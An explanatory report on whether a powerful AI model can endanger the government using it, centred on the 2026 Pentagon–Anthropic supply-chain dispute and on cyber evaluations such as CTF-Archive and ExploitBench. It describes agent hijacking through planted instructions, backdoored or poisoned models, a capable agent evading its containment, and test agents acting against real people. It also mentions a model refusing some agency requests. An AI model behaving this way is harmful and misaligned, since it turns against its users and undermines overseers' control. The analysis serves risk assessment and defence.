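# Can a powerful AI model be a security risk to the government that uses it? Cyber capability, supply-chain risk and the evidence from evaluations

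## The question and the background it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can work on computer code as well as ordinary text. The strongest models can find security flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. Governments want this ability because they run a lot of old, complicated software that hackers constantly attack. But some officials argue that such a model can also endanger the government that uses it, because an outsider might hijack it, or its supplier might tamper with it or withdraw it. In the spring of 2026, the US government acted on both the desire for this ability and the concern about its risks.

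On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, the American maker of Claude. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration and recent court papers call the Department of War) designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products someone might sabotage or manipulate. These actions followed a contract dispute in which the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

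On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The company gave it to only about 40 organisations because it considered the model's ability to attack too dangerous for a wider release. Trump had told agencies to drop Anthropic in February, and a federal court had blocked that government-wide ban in March while the company's lawsuit went on. Now some of those agencies wanted Mythos. The Treasury wanted to use it to find flaws in its own software, according to a Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald, *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*. On 14 April the government's chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, emailed Cabinet departments, including the Pentagon, about protections that might let them use the model. Axios' *Scoop* of 19 April 2026 reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence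 agency, was already using it. A month later, government lawyers were in court defending the designation.

How much the government used Mythos that spring is less clear than the headlines suggested. The report that the NSA was using it came from two unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). Barbaccia promised nothing in his email, and a spokesperson for his office told Nextgov/FCW that it was giving nobody access (*OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies'*, 2026). In June, Defense One (2026) was still reporting worries that some of the agencies hackers most want to break into might lack clear direction on the model or steady access to it. The government was clearly interested, however. The California court lists among its undisputed facts that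 Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies, gave government partners access and discussed collaboration with the White House.

Elly Rostoum, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, called the combination "a telling contradiction." Whether it is a contradiction depends on which danger officials meant, and they used one name for several. The dispute raises the more general question of whether a powerful AI model can be a security risk to the government that uses it, and what evidence would show that it is.

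### Vulnerabilities, exploits and zero-days

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do what its owner never intended, such as hand over data or run a stranger's commands. An exploit is the input or code that takes advantage of the mistake. Programs contain many mistakes, but most are useless to an attacker, and even a vulnerability may be very hard to exploit.

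A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, and so has had zero days to fix. Attackers prize zero-days because they work even on machines with every available update installed. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a patch, a corrected version of the program. The flaw is then no longer a zero-day, but attackers can still use it against any machine whose owner has not installed the patch, and a large organisation can take months to patch all its machines.

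The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 shows that repairing software and attacking it can require much the same knowledge. The flaw was in OpenSSL, a free program that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic. One feature let a visitor's computer check that the server was still connected. The visitor sent a short message and a number giving its length, and the server sent the message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the number matched the message's actual length. A visitor could therefore send a single letter, give its length as 64,000, and receive the letter followed by about 64,000 characters from the adjacent part of the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. The repair was a short check that discards any request whose stated length is longer than its message, so anyone who noticed that this check was missing knew both how to fix the flaw and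 how to exploit it.

Most flaws take more work than Heartbleed, but the steps are similar. Someone reads the code, suspects a mistake, and builds an input to test whether it is real. That input is often already a crude exploit. The defender then writes a patch, while the attacker makes the exploit reliable. Because the first steps are the same for both, a developer cannot easily train a model to be good at defence and bad at attack. People in the field call a capability that serves both purposes "dual-use".

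The outcome depends on who finds a flaw first. Defenders are entitled to search their own code and can do so before releasing it, but an attacker needs only one flaw on one unpatched machine. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos to try to give defenders a head start, and according to Axios the organisations with access were mostly scanning their own systems for flaws. Running the same scan on someone else's system is an early step in an attack.

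### Weights and agents

A trained model consists of weights, a very long list of numbers adjusted during training. Running the model means doing arithmetic with those numbers on the input text. The weights are stored in files, which anyone with access can copy. Whoever has the weights can run the model or alter it, for instance by training it further.

For most commercial models, the company keeps the weights on servers it controls or rents, and customers send their text there. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Governments with secret networks often want a copy that runs inside their own systems. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The US District Court for the Northern District of California took it as undisputed that Anthropic's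 role there ends once it has provided the model. The deployed copy does not change on its own, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and an update means training a new model to replace the old one. Anyone who raises a concern about "the model" therefore needs to specify which copy they mean and who controls it.

An engineer can read an ordinary program line by line, but nobody can yet read the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights and say with confidence how the model will behave in every case. A model could therefore, at least in principle, contain a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains some trigger.

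A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a command line or an email account, and lets it act over many steps, receiving the result of each action as new input. An agent can get much further with a repair or an attack than a chatbot that answers one question at a time. It can also act on its mistakes. The California court notes that models sometimes depart from what their developers intended, and that the risk rises when they act with little human supervision. Connecting a model to tools also exposes it to agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read. For example, an attacker might send an email with a line telling the agent to forward a confidential file, and the agent might do it.

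### Three claims about danger

People who call a model a security risk may be making any of three claims. Each claim needs different evidence, and a person can consistently accept one and reject the other two.

**The model is dangerous in an enemy's hands.** This worry was behind the limited release of Mythos, and it came up again in June 2026, when the Commerce Department put export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* describes the background as concern that the military intelligence services of China, Russia or other countries might misuse advanced models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls at the end of the month, after an evaluation of what he called "diversion risks", the risk of the models reaching the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration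 lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Supporting a claim like this requires evidence of what the model can do in an attack, how much that adds to the tools attackers already have, and how likely they are to get hold of it. None of this evidence would show whether an American agency's own copy is safe. If anything, it is a reason for the agency to use the model soon, before somebody else uses a similar one to attack its network.

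**The model is dangerous inside the government's own systems if it is compromised.** Compromise here means any event after which the model acts against its user's interests, whether the cause is an outsider, the supplier or a fault in the model's training. Under Secretary Emil Michael made a claim of this kind in a Pentagon memorandum of 2 March 2026, which the California court quotes. He wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Evidence would have to come from the particular model and installation, and show whether testers can hijack the model, who could have changed its weights between training and delivery to the government's servers, and what it can reach once it is running. A high score on a hacking test does not answer these questions, though it may help indicate how much damage a compromised model could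 do.

**The supplier is unreliable, or may interfere.** Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports the Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic might "pull the plug" because of its views on AI safety. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief on the government's side, argues more carefully that a vendor that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. One could settle most of this question without running the model, by examining the contracts, who has technical access to the running system, and how the company has behaved.

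The last two claims overlap. If a supplier secretly alters a model so that it works against the customer, that is a compromise caused by the supplier. If the supplier openly refuses a use or declines to renew a contract, the customer loses a tool, which can be serious in the middle of a military operation, but the model has not been compromised. In a middle case, a model refuses a task because of the way its developer trained it. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version.

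Michael's memorandum treats backdoors, contract terms and Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as raising the same risk. The difference between these claims mattered once the case reached court. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, and its remaining case against Anthropic in particular was that it could not trust the company. Any danger of compromise remains after that concession, but it applies to Anthropic's competitors as well. Judge Gregory Katsas of the federal appeals court in Washington made a similar distinction at a hearing in May, suggesting that one could set aside the fear of a remote "kill switch" and the model would still be unpredictable.

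Whether the government contradicted itself that spring also depends on which claim its officials believed. An official could think Anthropic too unreliable to depend on in combat and still want Mythos for scanning code, because an interrupted scan does little harm. It is much harder to see why an official who believed Anthropic would plant a backdoor would let its model search a government network for weak points. In August, the California court found the government's conduct inconsistent with any genuine fear of sabotage and ruled against the government. In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under a different statute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court relied largely on Claude's built-in restrictions and on doubt about whether it would perform as needed. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear that case.

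The sections that follow are mainly about compromise, and about how anyone establishes a claim of any of the three kinds.

### Who produces the evidence

This report refers often to two government bodies that test advanced AI models. The US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, which imposed the June export controls. CAISI's British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), through which British security agencies got access to Mythos.

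The NSA and the Pentagon both use and judge AI models. The NSA spies on foreign communications and helps protect secret American networks, so it can exploit a newly found security flaw to spy or have the flaw patched to protect those networks. The Pentagon buys AI for uses ranging from office work to military operations, and it decides which suppliers to shut out of its systems.

The AI companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the models and test them before anyone else can. They also compete for government work. Axios' *Scoop* of 29 April 2026 notes that OpenAI and Google had both accepted the "all lawful purposes" terms that Anthropic refused. A company knows more about its own model than any agency does, and it has an interest in what the agency concludes. According to an unnamed company official in the Bloomberg story, Anthropic briefed CAISI staff and others before the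 limited release of Mythos on what the model could do in attack and defence. At least part of what the government knew about Mythos at that stage therefore came from Anthropic.

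## The argument that a capable model is a hazard to its own user

An agency that wants a model like Mythos wants it because the model is good at finding flaws. The same skill can be a reason to keep the model out, if someone might turn it on the agency's own systems. Officials, judges and analysts have stated parts of this argument, often while arguing about something else. Put together, it runs like this:

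1. The model can find flaws in software and exploit them.
2. The agency gives the model access to its code, networks or secrets.
3. Someone or something could compromise the model, so that it acts against the agency.
4. The more capable the model is, the more harm a compromise does.
5. Even with precautions, the remaining risk outweighs the benefit of using the model and is greater than the risk of using an alternative.

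The conclusion rests mostly on the fifth premise, since an agency plainly shouldn't use a model that does it more harm than good. The other four premises are supposed to explain why a very capable model would do so.

### Who has stated each premise

The claim that models can find and exploit flaws has the widest support. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, called Mythos by far the best automated system in the world for this work and close to the very best human experts. Michael Sulmeyer, who used to run cyber policy at the Pentagon, said Mythos had found a 27-year-old bug in some widely used software. Buchanan's tie to Anthropic calls for some caution about his assessment. The next section covers the government's own measurements.

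The second premise was true of Claude at the Pentagon. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. A model can also affect government systems it isn't connected to. The law firm Wiley reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (Wiley Connect) that Justice Department lawyers told the court the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. The Pentagon could forbid this by other means, but unless it does, it could still run code written by a model it has banned from its network.

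Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary whose memorandum gave the reasons for the designation, has stated the third premise most directly. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026), he worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it hallucinated on purpose or ignored instructions. In court, according to Lawfare, the government worried that undisclosed guardrails could endanger soldiers and civilians. At the May hearing in Washington, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Her remark supports less than Michael's claim does, because being unable to rule out a backdoor is not evidence that there is one.

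The government also changed its account of how a compromise would happen. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. A week later, as the California court noted, he wrote only about the risk from updates to the model. The change affects estimates of the risk, because the Pentagon can test an update before installing it or decline to install it.

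The fourth premise is a reconstruction. The argument needs it to connect a model's skill at hacking with the danger to its user, but the Pentagon gave other reasons for the designation. According to Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's 'Soul' Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*, Michael told CNBC that the problem was a company's policy preferences being "baked into the model". A model could have unwelcome preferences even if it were bad at hacking.

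Buchanan came closer to the fourth premise, although he was talking about attacks from outside. He said in the ChinaTalk interview that the most powerful cyberattacks in history had an automated component, which gave them their scale. One was NotPetya, a 2017 Russian attack that probably did more than $10 billion in damage. He also gave a counterexample from Ukraine, where Russian hackers caused a blackout by hand in 2015. A year later they tried an automated version, botched it, and cut the power for about an hour.

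The Pentagon asserted the fifth premise with very little argument. An internal memorandum of 6 March called Anthropic's AI an "unacceptable supply chain risk" for all the department's systems and networks, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Anthropic argued in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that he had failed to consider narrower procurement actions and operational controls, and the California court found no evidence in the record that the Pentagon had considered any alternative. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, accepted Hegseth's choice to make "a clean break" and avoid a slow inquiry into every use of Claude, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply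 Label* (2026) reports.

The comparison with alternatives is the least supported part of the argument. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. He was comparing the vendors' terms and, according to undisputed testimony that the California court cites, did not mention Claude being insecure or open to compromise.

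### Expected harm

Whether the fifth premise is true depends on amounts, and a simple formula helps to keep them apart:

**expected harm = p × h(a, c)**

Here *p* is the probability of a compromise within some period, say a year, and *h* is the harm if one happens. The harm depends on the model's access, *a*, and its capability, *c*. The fourth premise is that *h* rises with *c* when *a* stays the same.

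An agency choosing between a strong model and a weak one should expect less harm from the strong one whenever

**p(weak) ÷ p(strong) is greater than h(strong) ÷ h(weak).**

If compromising the strong model would do three times as much harm as compromising a weaker one, the strong model has to be more than three times as hard to compromise to pose less risk.

Suppose an agency wants a model to search its software for flaws and can choose either a strong model that is hard to hijack or a weaker one that is easier to hijack. The figures below are all invented. The strong model has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, which would cost the agency $50 million. The weaker model has a 4% chance of being compromised, which would cost $20 million. The first row of the table gives the expected harm on these figures, and each later row changes one assumption.

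| Assumption (invented figures) | Strong model, per year | Weak model, per year | Less expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1% × $50m = $0.5m | 4% × $20m = $0.8m | Strong |
| Capability adds more harm than first thought | 1% × $100m = $1.0m | 4% × $20m = $0.8m | Weak |
| The weak model is harder to hijack than first thought | 1% × $50m = $0.5m | 2% × $20m = $0.4m | Weak |
| The agency gives the strong model ten times as much work | 9.6% × $50m = $4.8m | 4% × $20m = $0.8m | Weak |
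| Each model also has a 2% chance of containing a backdoor that someone triggers | 3% × $50m = $1.5m | 6% × $20m = $1.2m | Weak |

On the starting figures, the strong model is the safer choice, even though a compromise of it would cost two and a half times as much. This result is fragile, as the second and third rows show, because the weak model becomes the safer choice if a compromise of the strong model would cost more than $80 million, or if the weak model's chance of compromise is below 2.5%.

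The fourth row is about how much people use a good tool. An agency will probably give a strong model more to do, and each extra document or program the model reads gives attackers another place to plant instructions. If the original workload has a 1% chance of compromise, ten times the work has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, assuming the chances are independent. Attackers learn from their failures, so the true figure could be higher.

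Resistance to hijacking protects a model against planted instructions but not against a backdoor inserted during training. The backdoor row adds the same 2% risk to both models, which removes most of the strong model's advantage because its chance of compromise triples while the weak model's rises by only half. (The sums ignore the small chance of a hijacking and a backdoor compromise in the same year.) In this example, the ranking flips once the shared risk passes 1%. An agency that compares models only by how well they resist hijacking could therefore pick the wrong one.

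These rows leave out the models' benefits, which the fifth premise also requires us to count. Suppose the strong model's repairs save the agency $3 million a year and the weak model's save $1 million. Even in the backdoor row, the agency then comes out $1.5 million ahead with the strong model and $0.2 million behind with the weak one, because the strong model's extra savings outweigh its added risk.

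The formula counts losses in money, which is a poor measure of a lost secret or a dead soldier, and it uses an average, which hides the worst case. A commander might reasonably refuse a tiny chance of losing a vital system in wartime even if the average loss is small. The bigger practical difficulty is that nobody has a good estimate of *p*, how often someone will compromise a model inside a government network in a year. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten could reverse almost any of these rankings.

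### Does harm really grow with capability?

The example assumed that a compromise of the strong model does more harm to the agency. That may not hold, because an attacker who has broken into a network doesn't have to use the model installed there. The attacker can run a strong model on other computers and send its commands into the network.

In the example, an attacker could hijack the weak model, use it as a foothold and then bring in a strong model to do the rest. A compromise would then cause $50 million in harm whichever model the agency used. The weak model's expected harm would rise to $2 million a year, four times the strong model's, so the agency should choose whichever model is harder to compromise.

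The test of the fourth premise is how much more harm an attacker who gets in can do with the installed model than with other tools. The model can add to the harm through its access, its trusted position, or skills the attacker lacks.

For theft, a hijacked agent's access matters most and its capability hardly matters. Forwarding an email takes no hacking skill, so a weak model would do it as well as Mythos. Capability starts to matter when the attacker wants something outside the model's permissions. To reach a server it has no password for, the model has to find and exploit a flaw, and a weak model would probably fail.

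A trusted position helps an attacker stay hidden. In the ChinaTalk interview, Sulmeyer described the stages of an attack as set out by Rob Joyce, a former head of the NSA's hacking unit: scouting the target, getting in, staying in, moving through the network and producing an effect. Sulmeyer thought AI might help most with staying in, because an intruder has to blend in with normal activity. A model the agency installed is already inside, and its activity is part of what looks normal. Capability indirectly makes hiding easier, because if the agency uses a model to hunt for flaws, its security staff expect the model to probe servers and may not notice when it probes one for someone else.

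How much an attacker gains from the model's skill depends on what they already have. A foreign intelligence service with its own hackers and models gains little by hijacking the agency's model. A criminal who can write a persuasive email but not an exploit could gain a lot, because one planted instruction might put an expert agent to work for them, where a weak model would get stuck. The agency would also be paying for the computing.

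An attacker gains most from hijacking an agency's model while few people have access to the strongest models, and gains less as such models spread. Buchanan expected the computing power Mythos needs to hold back imitators for a while. A few months later, *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?*, by the former Pentagon cyber official Mieke Eoyang, already grouped Mythos with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and with GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

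Networks with no connection to the outside are an exception. An attacker can't send commands to such a network from elsewhere, and bringing in a strong model would mean smuggling in a very large file and finding specialised hardware to run it on. The agency's own model may therefore be the only strong one the attacker can use. Isolating a network makes it harder to compromise, but the installed model's skill matters more if a compromise happens.

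The fourth premise is also somewhat plausible for a model that writes software. A compromised model could deliberately put a flaw into its code, and a model that is very good at spotting subtle flaws should be better at writing one that a reviewer will miss. An attacker using the model this way needs no connection to the network where the code will run.

### Corrupt employees and trusted software

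Governments already give access to their secrets to skilled employees who might be disloyal. The NSA hires expert hackers, any of whom might turn out to be corrupt. Such people are often dangerous because of their access rather than their skill at hacking. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off between 1979 and 2001, did much of his damage by handing over material that his job let him see. Agencies deal with this danger by vetting people, limiting what each person can reach and watching for odd behaviour, rather than by hiring less able people.

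A model is in some ways easier than an employee to turn against an agency. An attacker can do it by hiding a sentence in an email the model reads, which would not work on an employee, and a model has no fear of prison to deter it. The agency may also run thousands of copies of the model, all with the same weakness. But it can record everything the model reads and does, and delete it at the first sign of trouble.

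Vetting a company is a poor guide to the security of its later models. According to the California court, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks. Those checks were a reason to trust the company with classified work, but they could not show what would be in the weights of models it had not yet trained.

Antivirus software is a closer comparison, because it needs to read nearly every file on a machine and has broad permission to make changes. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove antivirus products from the Russian company Kaspersky. It cited the products' broad access to files, the company's ties to Russian intelligence and Russian laws that could compel the company to help. In terms of the formula, the department argued from high access and a worrying *p*, not from how capable the software was.

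SolarWinds, a Texas company, made a program that large organisations used to manage their networks. In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had tampered with the program's updates, so that customers installed the hackers' code along with the genuine product. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, as Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight* recounts. The program couldn't hack anything itself, but it was valuable to the attackers because customers trusted it and had given it a view of their whole network.

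SolarWinds also offers the best support for the fourth premise. Up to 18,000 customers installed the tainted update, but the White House later counted only nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the hackers went on to compromise. The hackers had reasons to be selective, since every extra break-in raised the chance of discovery. But they also had to do much of the follow-up by hand, and skilled people are scarce. If the program had been an expert agent, a copy could have done that work inside every network at once. This is Buchanan's point about automation and scale, applied to software that the victims installed themselves.

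XZ Utils, an even simpler program, shows that software can be dangerous because of where it runs, even if it can do very little. It compresses files and comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. Over about three years, a contributor gained the project's trust and the authority to change its code, then added a backdoor. Automated security tools missed it. Just Security reports that it was discovered in 2024 because one person noticed a computer using more processing power than it should have. Michael's rogue developer would do the same kind of thing to a model.

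Strong models may make tricks like these harder to carry out in ordinary software. Eoyang argues that manufacturers can no longer count on hiding a backdoor, because customers will soon be able to scan products with models like Mythos, and that a product's country of origin should therefore matter less. Jordan Schneider, who edits ChinaTalk, cautioned that next year's models may be able to create flaws that this year's can't find. Eoyang was writing about products such as routers and drones, and her argument is harder to apply to the models themselves, because a model's weights can't yet be checked as confidently as a router's code. A government might use a model to check its other suppliers' products, but it would still have to take the model itself partly on trust.

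At the other extreme, a model might run on a single computer with no network connection. Staff would carry code to it on a disk and carry its findings away. If someone had planted a backdoor in this model, it could not send secrets to anyone or attack another machine. It could still leave a serious flaw out of its report or suggest a repair that opened a new hole. Either would do harm only if a person acted on the model's output, and the agency could check that output with another model. A very capable model in this position is probably less dangerous than a mediocre one with an administrator's password. The argument could work only if it were about a capable model with particular access, because no one can judge whether a model is a security risk without knowing what it can reach.

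### Capability is not a way in

One objection is that the argument confuses the size of the harm with its likelihood. An attacker can hijack a model through the material it reads, and a rogue developer can poison it in training, whether or not the model is good at hacking. Capability increases the harm from a compromise but doesn't cause the compromise. If *p*, the probability of compromise, were zero, the expected harm would be zero however capable the model was.

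The objection is right that a hacking score is no evidence for the third premise. But it does little to weaken the case the Pentagon made, because Michael did not base his argument on the model's hacking skill.

A defender of the argument should reply that *p* depends partly on capability. Attackers will work harder to hijack a model that would be more useful to them, and agencies tend to give a capable model more work and wider permissions. Capability can also help cause a compromise. A model's training may leave it pursuing something that its user doesn't want. A weak agent that goes wrong in this way usually just fails, but an agent that is expert at finding flaws might find a way around the controls meant to contain it.

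Greater capability could also reduce the risk, since a more capable model may be better at recognising and ignoring a planted instruction. A later section covers attempts to measure which effect is larger.

### The argument fits every equally capable model

None of the first four premises refers to a supplier, so if they are true of Claude, they are also true of any other model with similar skill and access. The government in effect conceded this in California. Judge Rita Lin went further in the court's order there, observing that many defence IT vendors could slip unwanted functions into their updates if they wanted to.

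Officials did not act as though they believed that any capable model is a hazard to its user. While the Pentagon was removing Claude, it was bringing xAI's models into classified work and trying to add Google's. Michael said he wanted all of them, according to Fortune. Having several suppliers limits the damage if one withdraws, but it also gives an attacker more models to try.

An argument can apply widely and still be sound. Someone who accepts all five premises could conclude that the government should keep every such model away from its most sensitive systems, or use them all under the same strict controls. The objection shows only that singling out one company requires an additional fact about that company.

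The best reply is to supply such a fact about *p*, the chance of compromise. Two models with equal skill and access can differ in *p* if one developer guards its weights badly or has more reason to interfere. The government's added fact was that it did not trust Anthropic. Lin thought this distrust stemmed from the company's public criticism of the Pentagon and gave no reason to expect sabotage. The D.C. Circuit, applying a broader statute, sided with the government. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing work that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

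That fear does single out a supplier, but Katsas described an unreliable supplier rather than a compromised model. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, complained that on the majority's reading a contractor who can enforce such limits poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. The quotation appears in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in the case. On that reading, *p* in the formula becomes 1 for any supplier that builds its own limits into a product and won't remove them. The risk then depends on *h*, which here is the harm from losing a tool at a bad moment. That harm grows with how heavily the Pentagon relies on the model, and it would be much the same if the model could not hack at all.

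## How governments measure offensive cyber capability

The argument that a capable model endangers its own user starts from the claim that models can find and exploit flaws in software. Most of the public government evidence for this claim comes from CAISI and UK AISI. Their results also help to estimate how much harm a compromised model could do and how soon attackers will have an equally capable one. The NSA also tests models, but its tests are classified.

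Offensive cyber capability involves several skills, and no test covers all of them. The simplest tests are self-contained puzzles. Harder ones require the model to produce a working exploit for real software or carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. In each case, the model works as an agent until it finishes or reaches a limit, which testers set in steps or in tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes).

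### Capture-the-flag puzzles

Capture-the-flag began as a contest for human hackers. The organisers hide a string of characters, called the flag, where players can reach it only by breaking into something, such as a badly written program or a weakly encrypted file. Players submit the string to prove they got in, so a computer can check whether an attack worked.

CAISI's version, CTF-Archive, has 285 difficult challenges from a cybersecurity platform that Arizona State University developed. The score is the percentage of challenges the model solves. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model has a budget of one million "weighted" tokens. CAISI counts each token the model writes as one weighted token and each token it reads as 0.02, plus another 0.23 if the token is new. The low rate for repeats matters because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. An agent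 that writes 300,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which only one million are new, uses 300,000 + 400,000 + 230,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens, nearly its whole budget.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of the challenges, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April, solved 65.6%. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, solved 39.3%. CAISI ran only some of the challenges on DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, and estimated its score at 32%.

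UK AISI has a similar collection of what it calls narrow cyber tasks, sorted by the experience a person would need to solve them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 of these tasks. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight required an expert with ten or more years in the field. Models got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI.

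Testers also have to decide whether to let the model use the internet. Real attackers have internet access, but it also lets a model look up published solutions to old challenges. When CAISI reviewed transcripts from Cybench, an older set of 40 challenges, it found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up an answer online. UK AISI had a more serious problem. It reported in August 2026 that agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber test. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and has since resumed most of its testing, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

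### Exploit development

Capture-the-flag puzzles are designed to be solvable, whereas real software has unplanned flaws and defences that engineers added to stop attackers from exploiting them. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models against such defences using 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. V8 is a hard target, and Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any one of these flaws, even though it has already patched them.

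The model gets a short description of the flaw, the patch that fixed it, V8's source code from before the repair, and working copies of both the vulnerable and the repaired program, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. This is the position of an attacker who studies a new patch and tries to break into machines whose owners haven't installed it. The model has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool, and it can submit any number of attempts within that limit.

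Lee and Brumley divided the work into five stages and gave the model credit for up to 16 achievements, called flags. An important boundary is V8's "sandbox", an area of memory meant to contain the damage if something in V8 goes wrong. The last two columns of the table show on how many of the 41 flaws each model earned at least one flag at that stage in any of three runs.

| Stage | Flags | What the model has to do | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
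|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the flaw | 2 | Make V8 run the faulty function and the faulty lines | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger it | 3 | Make the vulnerable program crash or misbehave when the repaired one does not | 37 | 27 |
| Control memory inside the sandbox | 4 | Locate and forge V8's internal objects, and read and write memory there | 35 | 13 |
| Control memory outside the sandbox | 5 | Work out where parts of the program sit in memory, then read and write anywhere in it | 21 | 2 |
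| Take over the program | 2 | Redirect V8 to an address of the attacker's choosing, then run the attacker's own code | 18 | 1 |

The final flag, arbitrary code execution, means the attacker can make the program run any code they like. Mythos Preview achieved this on 18 flaws. GPT-5.5 didn't achieve it under the standard conditions, but did on one flaw when it worked through OpenAI's own coding tool. None of the other seven models, all publicly available, achieved it. An average Mythos Preview run cost about $204.

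The marking is automatic and hard to cheat. For example, the grading program tests whether a model can read memory outside the sandbox by putting a random number there and checking whether the exploit returns it. To earn the flag for code execution, the exploit has to rename part of the running program with a random label, which ordinary web code can't do. The exploit must pass three rounds with different random values, so a model can't succeed by memorising an address that worked once.

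CAISI built its own version of ExploitBench with the same 300-step limit. The main score is the percentage of available flags a model collects. Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive, so an agency that looked at only one of the tests could misjudge which model is more capable.

A percentage of flags can also mislead, because it gives credit for incomplete exploits. If all 16 flags are available for every flaw, a model that crashed V8 every time and never got any further could collect five of them, or 31%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32% but achieved code execution on none of the 41 tasks. The most capable models achieved it on 20, on average. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi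 K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the average overall score of the leading American models as 76.2%, a little over twice Kimi K3's. The overall scores therefore understate the gap in completed exploits, which are what an attacker needs. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) deals with this problem by reporting separately how often a model gets beyond the sandbox.

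The joint assessment of Kimi K3 gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24%, where CAISI had reported 21.4% two weeks earlier. CAISI gives no reason for the change in either document. The difference is about 17 of 656 possible flags. CAISI put the standard error of the first score at 0.9 points, and if the second score is about as precise, the difference between them is roughly twice its own standard error. A difference of that size could arise by chance, though not very often, or from a change in the set-up.

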